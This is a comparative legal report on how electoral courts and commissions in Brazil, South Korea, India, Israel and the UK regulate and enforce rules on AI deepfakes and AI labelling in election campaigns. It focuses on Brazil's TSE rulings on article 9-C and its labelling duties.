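# How electoral courts and commissions have enforced rules on generative AI in campaigns

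## Who polices AI in election campaigns, and with what powers

Generative AI is software trained on many existing examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. Since late 2023, several countries have adopted rules on its use in election campaigns. The bodies that apply these rules range from courts that can cancel a candidacy to regulators that can only ask a social network for help. Brazil has unusually detailed rules and many decisions applying them. South Korea, India, Israel and the United Kingdom have assigned enforcement to institutions with quite different powers.

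### What the technology does in a campaign

To fake a voice, a model needs a recording of the speaker and a script. Early fake videos altered existing footage, typically by putting one person's face on another's body. As Coura, Liz and Gomes note in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, current models can build a whole scene from a written description, without existing footage.

During South Korea's 2022 presidential race, the People Power Party released videos in which an AI avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, gave cheeky answers to submitted questions, and younger voters liked them. A few months later, some of the party's candidates in local elections used the avatar to fabricate endorsements from Yoon, by then president. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), the election commission had little authority to act because the election law contained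 no penalty for such videos.

Other fakes mislead voters about the election itself. In October 2025 a fabricated video showed Catherine Connolly, a candidate for president of Ireland, announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was cancelled. Connolly went on to win. On the eve of city elections in Buenos Aires in May 2025, a fake showed Mauricio Macri, the former president of Argentina, announcing that the candidate Silvia Lospennato had withdrawn and asking people to vote for a rival list. Lawand (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y propaganda electoral digital*, writes that such fakes can reach millions of voters within hours, while checking, reporting and removing them takes much longer. Lawand considers some uses of synthetic material legitimate, including clearly identified creative or comic content.

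The vocabulary varies between legal systems. Synthetic content means images, audio or video made or altered with AI or an equivalent technology. *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), the first regulation of AI by Brazil's highest electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, also includes text in its definition. A deepfake is synthetic content that creates or alters a person's image or voice, though countries differ on what legally counts as one, and Brazilian judges disagree among themselves. Campaign advertising is material that the law treats as seeking or opposing votes, even if it doesn't contain the words "vote for". Under the same Brazilian resolution, judges may infer a request for votes from any expression that amounts to one.

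### Five kinds of authority

Brazil concentrates the most power in one institution. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE, from its Portuguese name) writes the campaign rules and judges cases under them. The regional electoral courts (TREs), one for each state, rank below it, followed by local electoral judges. A dispute over a mayoral race starts with a local judge, one over a governorship starts in the regional court, and one over the presidency goes straight to the TSE.

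In Israel, the power to order removal belongs to one judge, the Supreme Court justice who chairs the Central Elections Committee. For the election to the 26th Knesset, the Israeli parliament, the chair is Noam Sohlberg, the court's deputy president. Parties petition the chair for an injunction under a 1959 law on campaign methods. In one case (Central Elections Committee, 2026), the Likud party petitioned against its rival Gadi Eisenkot over digitally generated images of Israeli soldiers. Israel National News reported that in July 2026 Sohlberg ordered Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich and his party to take down an AI video showing a figure resembling Eisenkot shaking hands with the Palestinian leader Mahmoud Abbas.

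The Israeli chair has been more reluctant than Brazil's judges to make rules. In an earlier case, Sohlberg declined a request to require labels on AI content, holding that the legislature should have the first chance to address the question, according to S. Horowitz's *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*. The committee issued disclosure rules on 26 July 2026, only after the Knesset had amended the 1959 law, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* (2026).

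South Korea's National Election Commission (NEC) works more like an inspectorate. It has had a special response team of 440 people since December 2025, runs a detection program called Aegis, asks for illegal posts to be deleted, and reports the worst cases to the police. By 20 May 2026, two weeks before local elections, it had requested the deletion of 8,832 posts and filed two criminal complaints, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. One complaint concerned a would-be district mayor who had posted a fake news report claiming that *TIME* magazine had picked him to lead the district. The commission can also impose fines itself. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reports that one of the commission's local branches fined two people 5 million won (about $3,400) each.

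The Election Commission of India (ECI), the constitutional body that runs the country's elections, acts mainly on the parties. It instructs them to keep deepfakes out of their campaigns and to remove fake content quickly once someone points it out. It relies on the Model Code of Conduct (MCC), the rules of behaviour for parties and candidates during an election. In *ECI states position on enforcement of MCC during first month* (2024), the commission promised not to "overlap or overrun" the judicial process. Criminal cases are handled separately, and were before the commission issued any instruction on deepfakes. Deccan Herald's *Remove fake content within 3 hours, EC tells political parties* (2024) mentions takedowns and criminal complaints over fake videos of the home minister, Amit Shah, and the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi.

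The United Kingdom's Electoral Commission has no power to remove content. When it launched a deepfake detection pilot in April 2026, it said it would not take content down itself but might ask platforms to do so or refer material to the police. During the May elections its software checked about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these seriously misleading and passed them to social media companies or the police, according to remarks by the commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, reported by Ball (2026) in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. When Eichler (2026) asked what happens if a platform refuses, Rangarajan said the commission's role "is not to police platforms" but to alert the right organisations, preserve evidence and inform the public. A statutory ban on AI deepfakes of politicians does not seem close. In a House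 of Lords debate at the end of November 2026, the government rejected calls for one, arguing that there is no reliable way to tell what is AI-generated, according to Mortimer (2026) in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*.

### Why Brazil's court did not need a new statute

South Korea's commission had to wait for parliament before acting against fake endorsements, and Israel's chair chose to wait. Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, wrote its own rule under powers it already had from older legislation. The Electoral Code of 1965 empowers the TSE to issue whatever instructions it considers suitable for carrying out the code. Law 9.504 of 1997, the general statute on elections, requires the court to issue, by 5 March of each election year, all the instructions needed to apply the law.

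The court adopted its AI rules through this routine, as amendments to its standing resolution on campaign advertising, number 23.610 of 2019. This is why Brazilian rulings on deepfakes cite a text older than the technology. The court amended the resolution in February 2024 and again two years later. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) records that, for the second amendment, a working group prepared a draft, the court held a public hearing on 4 February 2026 and collected 326 contributions on the advertising rules, and its members approved the text unanimously on 2 March, three days before the deadline.

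Justice Dias Toffoli defended this arrangement at a regional seminar in July 2026. The law delegates the adjustment of technological rules to the court, which he argued let Brazil respond faster than ordinary lawmaking could; the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *TSE defende integridade do voto e regras rígidas para IA* (2026) summarises the speech. Toffoli is not a neutral witness, but the comparison with Britain supports his point about delegation. Rangarajan complains of having to apply laws from 1983 and 2000 to the campaigns of 2026. Brazil's enabling laws are older, dating from 1965 and 1997, but they let the court update the rules.

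The objection is that a court is not a legislature. Brazil's 1988 Constitution does not expressly grant the electoral courts an independent power to make rules, and it provides that only a law can oblige people to do something or forbid them to do it. *Poder regulamentar do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* explains that government regulations can therefore usually fill in the details of a statute but cannot create new obligations, prohibitions or punishments. It also treats the electoral court's power to issue instructions as peculiar to the Brazilian system, which leaves open how far the ordinary limit binds the court. The court accepts at least part of that limit. In a March 2026 vote on the rules for opinion polls (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, *Instrução nº 0600043-39.2024.6.00.0000*), the rapporteur acknowledged that the court may not invent sanctions different from those in statute.

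The 2024 resolution's sanctions look fairly safe from legal challenge because they already existed: a fine under Law 9.504 of 1997, a criminal provision of the Electoral Code, and the loss of a candidacy or mandate for abuse of power. The ban on deepfakes is more vulnerable because it covers synthetic audio and video of a person even with that person's consent, which is difficult to read as a mere detail of the 1997 law.

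### From rule to appeal

A full case in Brazil begins with a complaint, usually from a rival candidate or party, that someone has broken a rule. The court issues an urgent order, the platform removes the content, and the case moves on to a judgment, a sanction and an appeal. A separate standing resolution governs the procedure. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral updated it in *Resolução nº 23.756* (2026).

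Brazilian judges hold what the law calls police power over campaign advertising, which lets them stop an illegal advertisement on their own initiative. This power has not traditionally extended to penalties. Under the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 22.034* (2005), a judge could halt an illegal practice and inform the public prosecutor, but could not open penalty proceedings without a request. According to the court's summary of his speech, Toffoli described judges as acting on their own initiative on both removal and penalties, which is hard to reconcile with the 2005 resolution.

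A full case can easily outlast a campaign, so a judge may begin with an urgent provisional order (*liminar* in Portuguese), which can require a platform to take the post down. If the post spreads falsehoods about the voting system or the electoral courts, the deadline can be shorter than 24 hours. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's 2024 resolution also requires platforms to immediately remove synthetic content that breaks the labelling rules, whether on their own initiative or under a court order. An order stays in force after polling day unless a court finds that the case has lost its purpose or that the post was lawful.

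Even if a post was removed weeks earlier, the court still decides whether it was illegal and can impose a fine. In serious cases the court can cancel a candidate's registration or remove an elected person from office (*cassação*). In its revised rules on electoral offences, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2026) classes unlawful synthetic content as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power.

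ElectionJudgments documents a case from the 2024 mayoral race in Fortaleza in which the outcome changed twice on appeal. A candidate posted a TikTok video with AI-altered images and voices of international public figures. The first judge fined the candidate R$15,000, the regional court of Ceará overturned the fine, and the TSE restored it and then refused a further appeal.

In other countries, several institutions share the enforcement. South Korea's election commission asks for prohibited content to be deleted, and if it files a complaint, the police, prosecutors and criminal courts take over. Argentina has no specific rule on AI, so its courts intervene after the event, applying an older offence of deceiving voters to fabricated video.

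### The first rules, and what counts as enforcement

The earliest rules appeared within five months of one another:

- **20 December 2023, South Korea.** The National Assembly passed an amendment to the Public Official Election Act, as Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* reported. It prohibits realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before a vote; Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) gives the wording in English. The Korea Times (2024) dates its entry into force to 29 January 2024.
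- **27 February 2024, Brazil.** The TSE approved Resolution 23.732, seven months before that year's municipal elections.
- **6 May 2024, India.** The commission issued its first instructions on deepfakes to the parties, with the campaign already under way. The Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) rests them on existing legislation, including the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the penal code.

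Enforcement in the strict sense begins when an authority orders someone to do something, rules that a person or company broke the law, or imposes a penalty. Adopting a rule on this list or threatening to use it does not count. On 28 February 2024, the day after the Brazilian vote, the court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, warned that candidates who used AI to harm their opponents would lose their registration or, if already elected, their mandate. Grattan's *Brazil Justice Moraes warns political candidates not to use AI against opponents* reported the warning. No candidate had been penalized at that point.

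By that standard, the 32 warnings that South Korea's commission had also issued by 20 May 2026 do not count, and its two criminal complaints only start a process that may end in a ruling. The thousands of deletion requests are harder to classify, because a request can remove a video from a network as thoroughly as a court order would, even though no judge has decided that the video was illegal. Adding those requests to Brazilian court orders would therefore give a total that means very little.

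## What counts as an illegal deepfake

Brazil's campaign rules ban deepfakes in a single paragraph, which judges have read in two ways. Under the objective reading, any campaign use of synthetic audio or video of a person to help or harm a candidate is illegal. Under the realism reading, the material must also seem authentic enough to deceive. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) unanimously adopted the objective reading in May 2026, but added realism to the definition in September, less than five weeks before the presidential election.

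### Article 9-C, clause by clause

Both readings start from article 9-C, which the court added to its advertising resolution in 2024. The article opens with a general ban on fabricated content. Paragraph 1 then adds a ban on deepfakes. TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), the judgment in the Fortaleza mayoral case, reproduces both texts, which differ on nearly every element:

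| Element | General ban | Deepfake ban (paragraph 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Campaign advertising | No mention |
| Material | Fabricated or manipulated content in any form | Synthetic audio, video or both, generated or manipulated digitally |
| Subject | Facts that are plainly false or out of context | The image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person |
| Harm | Potential to damage the balance of the election or the integrity of the process | No mention, but the aim must be to help or harm a candidacy |
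| Consent | No mention | No defence |

The general ban doesn't require AI, so an old photograph with a false caption could fall under it, but the complainant has to show that the claim is false and could do damage. Paragraph 1 requires neither, so even a true or flattering statement in a cloned voice breaks it. Consent is no defence, so on the literal wording a candidate who clones a willing ally breaks the rule just as a forger does. A party also can't use a synthetic version of its dead founder for an endorsement. The word "fictional" is the oddest part, since an invented person has no reputation to protect. It makes sense only if the rule is also meant to protect voters from invented witnesses.

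Paragraph 1 covers only audio and video, so a complaint about a faked photograph has to rely on the general ban or the labelling rules. Unlike the article's opening sentence, it doesn't mention campaign advertising. Coura and colleagues point out that a numbered paragraph in a Brazilian law is supposed to complete the opening sentence of its article or state an exception to it. A defence lawyer can therefore argue that the conditions in the opening sentence, including the one about campaign advertising, also apply to paragraph 1. But if all of them applied, paragraph 1 would ban nothing that the opening sentence doesn't already ban.

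Article 9-C also conflicts with article 9-B, which allows AI in campaign advertising as long as a label discloses it. Both articles use the verbs "create", "replace" and "alter", article 9-B for permitted uses and paragraph 1 of article 9-C for forbidden ones. A campaign that labels a cloned voice can cite article 9-B in its defense, while its opponent can cite article 9-C against it. Coura and colleagues compare this to a self-service counter, where each side picks the provision that suits its case. Their association of electoral lawyers sent proposed changes to the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) before the public hearings of February 2026. The TSE amended article 9-B in March and left article 9-C unchanged.

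### The objective reading: Fortaleza

The TikTok video at issue in Fortaleza used AI to alter the speech of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo so that they said they were "closed with Leitão", meaning firmly on the side of the candidate Evandro Leitão. The regional court of Ceará, which lifted Leitão's fine, did not believe the clip could help or harm a candidacy.

When the TSE restored the fine, Leitão's lawyers appealed with four arguments about the meaning of the rule:

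- The ban targets subtle manipulation that viewers can't notice, and this was an obvious joke with crude editing.
- The Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's constitutional court, had already held that freedom of expression covers satire and exaggeration.
- Regional courts had settled on the view that a deepfake must look plausible.
- Paragraph 1 applies only where the conditions in the opening sentence of article 9-C are met, including a false fact.

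All seven justices rejected the appeal in a virtual session that ended on 8 May 2026. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who wrote the opinion, held that falsifying digital content for electoral purposes is enough to violate the ban. The complainant does not have to prove that the video could mislead voters, because the ban has an "objective nature". Under this reasoning, neither the crude editing nor the regional court's doubt about the video's effect mattered.

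Cueva cited two 2025 decisions by single justices of the TSE. In one, Justice André Mendonça upheld a fine in São Paulo state over a video in which Donald Trump appeared to back a local candidate. In the other, Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques upheld a ruling by the regional court of Pernambuco against an Instagram video with an altered face and voice. These decisions lend only modest support to the hardest part of the Fortaleza judgment. The Trump video, as Cueva describes it, contained a plain falsehood, so the fine does not show how courts should treat a video that could fool nobody.

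Cueva's wording is not entirely consistent. The opinion describes the celebrity video as creating a false impression of support, and in one passage it treats paragraph 1 as a ban on content that distorts reality, which sounds more like the general ban. The holding is clear, however, and it left campaigns with a simple rule against such videos.

### The simulated Jair Bolsonaro

Eleven weeks later, a much more prominent case tested that rule. On 25 July 2026, the Liberal Party (PL) nominated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president at its national convention in São Paulo. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was under house arrest, serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. An AI-made version of him appeared on video instead.

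The simulated Bolsonaro began with a disclaimer that "this is a simulation of my image and my voice" made with AI, according to Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026). *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (Souza, 2026) reports that it then said Brazil had a future, and that it was Flávio Bolsonaro as president.

A federation of President Lula's Workers' Party and two allied parties took the video to the TSE, arguing that it was a forbidden deepfake and also early campaign advertising, because advertising could not legally begin until 16 August. Flávio Bolsonaro's lawyers replied that the video did not ask for votes. They called it a "technological puppet" with clear watermarks, comparable to the paper dolls and masks that campaigns have long used.

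Before the court ruled, two senior judges took opposing positions. One was Alexandre de Moraes, who was the TSE's president when it adopted the ban. By 2026 he was supervising Jair Bolsonaro's sentence at the Supreme Federal Court and had barred the former president from using social media, even through other people. Moraes gave the defence 48 hours to say whether Bolsonaro had authorised the video. Authorising it would have breached the order and could have sent Bolsonaro back to prison. If he had not authorised it, Moraes wrote, the senator and the party might have produced a deepfake that electoral law forbids. The lawyers answered that Bolsonaro had not authorised the video and could not have done so, given the isolation the courts had imposed.

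The other judge was Kassio Nunes Marques, the president of the TSE, whom Bolsonaro had nominated to the Supreme Federal Court. Nunes Marques told the press that using AI could not be treated as a crime and that the technology was part of everyday life. Souza took these remarks as a sign of how the case would go.

Moraes's argument fits the electoral rule poorly because he treats the missing authorisation as what could make the video a deepfake, while paragraph 1 applies with or without authorisation. On the objective reading, the party had broken the ban whatever Jair Bolsonaro had agreed to, and the disclaimer was no defence. The remaining question was whether the ban applied to a party convention.

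Lawyers disagreed about the video too. Luís Antônio da Silva Filho, an electoral lawyer interviewed by Correio Braziliense, saw a possible violation if the technology had simulated a statement that Bolsonaro never made. José Jance Marques, a lawyer who researches AI at the University of Brasília, told Souza that the rules do not prohibit people from generating avatars of themselves. He also argued that Bolsonaro must have taken part, because cloning services require the person being cloned to read out phrases and codes in a live check. This follows only if the party used a service with such a check.

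### The ruling of 1 September 2026

Justice Mendonça proposed a definition on 25 August, a week before the judgment, when he ordered the removal of a video showing Senator Flávio Bolsonaro in scenes that the senator's campaign called fake and AI-made. According to Crítica's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE* (2026), the decision separated deepfakes from other synthetic content. Audio or video would count as a deepfake only if it was realistic enough to be "objectively" capable of creating a false perception of authenticity. Other synthetic content would stay under the ordinary AI rules.

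The full court adopted a similar approach on 1 September. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) sets out the main points:

- **Definition.** AI-made or AI-manipulated content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to simulate a real recording. Its purpose must also be to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or speech of a person, who may be living, dead or fictional.
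- **Scope.** The ban applies only to campaign advertising. The vote was 5–2, with Cueva and Azevedo Marques dissenting.
- **Conventions.** Streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early advertising. Judges must look at the content, the language, the audience and the context. The vote was 4–3.

The court also split 4–3 on the outcome. Nunes Marques, as rapporteur, voted against the Workers' Party federation, and Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira agreed. Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented.

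Press accounts differ on some details. AP's *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reports the 5–2 vote as a vote on the definition, not on the limit on scope, though the justices may have voted on both together. Meio News reports that the rejected request was for urgent relief, while TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reports that it was for a fine.

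The accounts agree more closely on why the party escaped punishment. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) reports that most of the justices did not consider the simulated Bolsonaro to be campaign advertising. According to AP, the majority saw it as material for a private event before the candidacy became official. Because the majority decided that the video was not advertising, it did not need to settle whether the figure looked real or whether the spoken disclaimer made a difference. The case therefore barely tested the definition that the court wrote for the whole campaign.

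The dissenters appear to have had two different objections. Aranha seems to have accepted that the ban covers only advertising, and presumably thought this video was advertising. Cueva and Azevedo Marques rejected that limit, which is consistent with a literal reading of paragraph 1, since it does not mention advertising.

Calling the convention a private event is the weakest part of the majority's reasoning. Moraes had described the video as widely shared on social networks, and a former president's endorsement is hardly meant only for the delegates in the hall. The criteria for conventions leave judges some discretion. A court could treat the same clip differently if a campaign later reposts it as an advertisement, because the audience and context will have changed. Until a court does so, parties have an incentive to premiere such material at their own events and let supporters spread it.

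New membership doesn't fully explain the difference between the TSE's September ruling and its Fortaleza judgment in May. Only one seat had changed, and Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Ferreira had all joined the unanimous Fortaleza ruling. The two rulings are also partly compatible. At least in Mendonça's version of the test, realism depends on the clip itself. A judge can find a violation because a video resembles a real recording, without any evidence that voters believed it, and in that sense the offence remains objective. But the court's own definition now supports the defence of crude editing, which it dismissed in May. If Leitão's video was as clumsy as the lawyers said, it might well have been lawful under the September test.

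On the day of the judgment, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 cases, including some over simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls. No widely reported ruling since has narrowed or extended the test.

### Three hard cases

The regional court of Maranhão considered a case of satire in December 2024, well before the TSE did. In the town of Icatu, Glaudson de Oliveira Moraes had shared a video in WhatsApp groups that imitated a news flash from the television news programme *Jornal Nacional*, with a manipulated version of its presenter, William Bonner. The fake bulletin announced that the town's mayor and councillors had gone missing and then reappeared to ask for votes. The local branch of the Republicanos party called the video an illegal deepfake and early negative advertising,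 but the court disagreed.

As Rosário and Pereira (2024) explain in *Inteligência artificial e democracia*, criticism published before the official campaign counts as negative advertising only if it explicitly asks people not to vote for someone, attacks a person's honour or image, or spreads a fact known to be false. The court found none of these. It treated the "disappearance" as a subjective complaint about idle politicians and noted that the manipulation was unsophisticated. According to Rosário and Pereira, the abrupt cuts, oversized jingle and absurd story made the falsehood obvious to any average voter.

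The Icatu video is lawful under the September test because it was not advertising and did not look real. Under a strict objective reading, it could be illegal. The video altered the image and voice of Bonner, a living person, and mocked politicians shortly before an election. A judge would only have to decide whether its purpose was to harm a candidacy.

The case supports the realism reading less than it first appears to, because the court relied mainly on the law on early advertising. Its ruling therefore fits the TSE's limit on scope at least as well as the TSE's definition. If someone made the same joke with current tools and a flawless imitation of Bonner, the story would be just as absurd, but the clip would simulate a real recording. A test based on realism protects badly edited clips, whether or not they are satire, so it will protect less satire as the tools improve. Rosário and Pereira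 want judges to weigh the type of content, the context and the real potential for harm as well as the technical quality. That would protect a realistic version of the joke but make the rule less predictable.

In August 2026 the fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos found at least 50 TikTok videos of fake street interviews and testimonials in which AI-generated people talked about Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. In one, a reporter asks several young people how they will vote, and all of them choose Lula. In another, an elderly woman says she will vote for Flávio because the country needs renewal. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the videos together had 7.4 million views by 17 August, and that 18% of them gave no indication that the people were AI-generated.

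The word "fictional" in paragraph 1 matters here because the videos don't use any real person's likeness. They mislead viewers about whether ordinary people support a candidate, even if everything said about the candidate is fair. The objective reading easily covers them, including those with an AI notice. The September definition probably covers them too, because the court kept fictional persons in it and a fake street interview works only if it looks real.

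A bigger obstacle is that the rule covers only campaign advertising, and all of the videos appeared before the campaign officially started. Experts who spoke to Aos Fatos thought that electoral law prohibits AI-generated fictional characters, but said that assigning responsibility is harder when the makers have no visible link to a campaign. A judge would also have to decide whether a fictional woman announcing her vote counts as asking for votes. TikTok removed all the videos that Aos Fatos had identified under its own rules on edited and AI-generated media, without a court having to decide that question.

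When a model generates a whole scene, the complainant has no source video to compare it with. Paragraph 1 covers this case in principle, because it bans content "generated" as well as "manipulated" and includes the verb "create". The September definition does the same. The video that Justice Mendonça ordered off the internet in August seems to be an example, because he suspended it for not containing real footage of Flávio Bolsonaro.

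Coura and colleagues would instead ban, without exception, any manipulation that reuses identifiable existing material to simulate a real person. They would allow labeled, newly generated content that neither draws on such material nor simulates a specific person. Lies would fall under the general ban whatever tool produced them.

The proposal has a gap for wholly generated videos of real people, which is where the technology is heading. Such a video of a governor accepting a bribe, for example, would not qualify as permitted content because it simulates a specific person. But it may reuse no identifiable recording, so it doesn't clearly meet the condition for the absolute ban either. A complainant would have to rely on the general ban and prove that the video was false and potentially harmful. Coura and colleagues observe that wholly generated content and altered recordings have become hard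 to tell apart, which is a good reason not to make the law depend on the difference.

They also describe the 2024 race for mayor of São Paulo, in which Tabata Amaral's campaign used a deepfake and then replaced the advertisement with one that used a different manipulation technique, which the rules did not forbid. The legal challenge failed, in their view partly because both the lawyers and the judge handled the technical questions badly.

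Generated scenes also raise the problem of resemblance, because a model can produce a figure who looks somewhat like a politician without copying any photograph. A complaint summarised in a TSE decision alleged that the images in an unlabelled AI football video resembled real people, particularly Flávio Bolsonaro. Neither reading defines how close the likeness must be.

### Predictability against room for harmless use

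The case for the objective reading rests mostly on speed and proof. During a campaign, judges often have to rule on a video within a day or so, and whether someone used AI to make a person speak is an easier question than whether the video would fool a voter. Article 9-I, which the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral added in March 2026, makes the first question easier still. It lets a judge reverse the burden of proof when the manipulation would be excessively difficult for the complainant to prove. The person responsible for the content must then explain how and at which stages AI was used, and show that the information is true. That explanation can settle a dispute about technique, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the finished clip looks real.

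Not requiring realism also has a procedural advantage, because in appeals like Leitão's the TSE can reclassify the facts a lower court has found but cannot re-examine the evidence. Cueva could restore the fine because nobody disputed that the celebrities' speech was artificial. If the offence depends on realism, a regional court's finding that a video looks crude may be much harder to overturn, and states may end up with different thresholds. The TSE could avoid this by treating realism as a question of law.

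However, the objective reading is less predictable than its defenders suggest, because specialists disagree about whether candidates may clone their own voices. Coura and colleagues read paragraph 1 as banning avatars, dubbing and voice clones of candidates even when nobody intends to deceive. Jance Marques found no ban in the same resolution on people's avatars of themselves. Taken literally, the rule might also cover a computer-animated mascot that praises a candidate, since the mascot is arguably a fictional person with a synthetic voice.

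The realism reading handles the mascot and obvious jokes well. It also makes the ban easier to defend against the objection that the TSE may only fill in the details of existing statutes, because a narrower ban stays closer to the law's older concern with deception. Mendonça justified the distinction on grounds of legal certainty, which supporters of the objective reading also claim as an advantage of theirs. South Korea's legislators took a similar approach, writing realism into their ban from the start.

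It does little for honest uses of cloned voices. Coura and colleagues are concerned for candidates who use clones to cut costs or to reach voters with disabilities. Because a good clone is meant to be realistic, using one in campaign advertising still seems to meet the September definition, and the candidate's consent does not exempt it.

Under Mendonça's wording, a prominent label might prevent the "false perception of authenticity" and so take a realistic clip outside the ban. The definition that the press reported after the vote refers instead to realism sufficient to simulate a real recording, which seems to depend only on the images and sound, regardless of any label. The difference matters because labels can get lost when people share part of a clip. The simulated Bolsonaro said at the start that it was not the real man, but anyone who shared only the last ten seconds would have left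 that statement out.

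## Rules that require AI content to be labelled

Brazil lets campaigns use AI material that falls outside its deepfake ban if they tell voters that it is AI, as Article 9-B of the advertising rules requires. This duty covers much more material than the ban, because it applies to pictures and print as well as sound and video, and to accurate content as well as false.

### What article 9-B requires

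The duty to label arises when campaign advertising uses synthetic content to create, replace, omit or merge images or sounds, to change their speed or to lay one over another. The original text, in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's (TSE) *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), mentioned only AI. In March 2026 the TSE added "or equivalent technology", so a campaign is now unlikely to avoid the duty by arguing that its editing software isn't AI. The complainant doesn't have to show that the content is false or harmful. A truthful advertisement about a shortage of school places still needs a label if AI generated the classroom it shows.

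Whoever is responsible for the advertising must provide the label. It must state explicitly, prominently and accessibly that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and which technology the advertiser used. "Made with AI" probably gives both pieces of information, whereas "Illustrative image" gives neither, but the article doesn't say how precisely the advertiser must identify the technology.

During the consultation before the March 2026 amendments, one contributor asked the court to require the name of the tool and a notice that stayed visible or audible throughout. The contributor argued that naming the tool would help investigators reconstruct how a campaign had made an advertisement. The TSE's table of contributions records the proposal as rejected and gives no reason.

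The position of the notice depends on the medium:

| Medium | Where the notice goes |
|---|---|
| Audio | At the start |
| Still image | In a watermark and in the audio description |
| Video | At the start, in a watermark and in the audio description |
| Print | On every page or side that uses the AI content |

An audio description is a spoken account of the images for people who can't see them. The article sets no minimum size for the watermark and no standard wording, whereas India's election commission has issued specifications for its labels. Brazilian judges must decide what counts as prominent, though a barely visible label like the one on a Spanish campaign advertisement would be hard to defend. A weakness of the audio rule is that anyone who tunes in halfway through a radio advertisement misses the notice.

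Three kinds of routine work need no label:

- adjustments that improve the quality of the image or sound;
- graphic elements of a campaign's visual identity, vignettes and logos;
- customary marketing techniques, such as a montage that makes candidates and supporters appear to have posed for one photograph.

The first exception clearly covers removing wind noise from a recorded speech, but making a candidate look ten years younger is harder to describe as an improvement in image quality.

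The exception for montages is the most open to abuse, because the finished picture shows a meeting that never took place. A contributor to the consultation proposed limiting it to authentic, existing photographs, with no altered facial features or simulated events, arguing that campaigns could otherwise claim the exception for images made with generative tools. The court marked this contribution as partly accepted. It left the exception unchanged but adopted another of the contributor's ideas, a form field in which buyers of paid political promotion can declare that they used AI. Platforms that sell such promotion must provide the field, and filling it in doesn't replace the label on the advertisement.

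Article 3-C extends the labelling rules to political content published outside the official campaign period, and applies them to the people and organisations that create or distribute the content, as well as to the platforms. This matters for cases such as the unlabelled football video, which the federal deputy Lindbergh Farias posted on 13 June 2026, according to the TSE's summary of the complaint. Campaign advertising could not legally begin for another two months.

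The advertising rules do not cover messages that individuals send by consent, either privately or in restricted groups. An unlabelled clip that would be illegal on a candidate's Instagram page can therefore be exempt when someone shares it in a family WhatsApp group.

Because platforms must remove unlabelled content immediately, the advertiser gets no grace period in which to add a label.

### What a label can and cannot make lawful

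A label satisfies the duty to disclose under article 9-B, but it does not by itself make the content lawful. Every other rule still applies, including the deepfake ban, which has no exception for labelled material. Three invented examples follow.

A candidate for governor may, for example, post an AI-generated picture of green hills behind a slogan, provided that a watermark says AI made it and the audio description also mentions the use of AI. The deepfake ban doesn't apply, because the picture is still and shows no person. If the campaign prints the picture on both sides of a leaflet, each side needs a notice.

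The general ban on plainly false facts could apply if a labelled picture showed a clean local river black with sewage and the text blamed the sitting governor. A judge might take the label as a sign that viewers would not read the picture literally, but the rules don't require judges to do so.

A jingle that a campaign generates with AI, including the singer's voice, needs a notice at the start of the recording. If the campaign releases it without one, the platform has to take it down. The campaign's best defence is the exception for vignettes. In Portuguese, a *vinheta* can be the short piece of music that introduces a broadcast, so a three-second jingle might qualify, although a judge could also read the exception as covering only graphics. A full song about the candidate would be hard to justify under either reading.

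Adding the notice would fix that breach, but the jingle might still be illegal. If an AI singer counts as a fictional person under the deepfake ban and sounds like a real recording, the labelled jingle meets the September 2026 definition of a deepfake. A court could avoid this strange result for an ordinary campaign song by holding that an anonymous singing voice does not represent any person, real or invented. An instrumental jingle would not raise this problem, and the ban clearly covers a clone of a famous singer's voice.

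If the campaign based the jingle on an existing song, the songwriter can also ask a judge to stop the campaign from using it, even if it is a parody. The songwriter only has to show that the campaign lacked express permission, and labelling the jingle as AI-generated does not defeat that complaint either.

The third example is an advertisement in which an AI clone of a football star asks people to vote for a candidate. It has a spoken notice at the start, a watermark and a correct audio description, so it meets every requirement of article 9-B. The advertisement is still illegal because it uses realistic synthetic audio and video of a living person to help a candidate, even if the star gave written permission. The campaign's only possible defence is that a prominent label makes the clip less realistic in law, and that question is unsettled.

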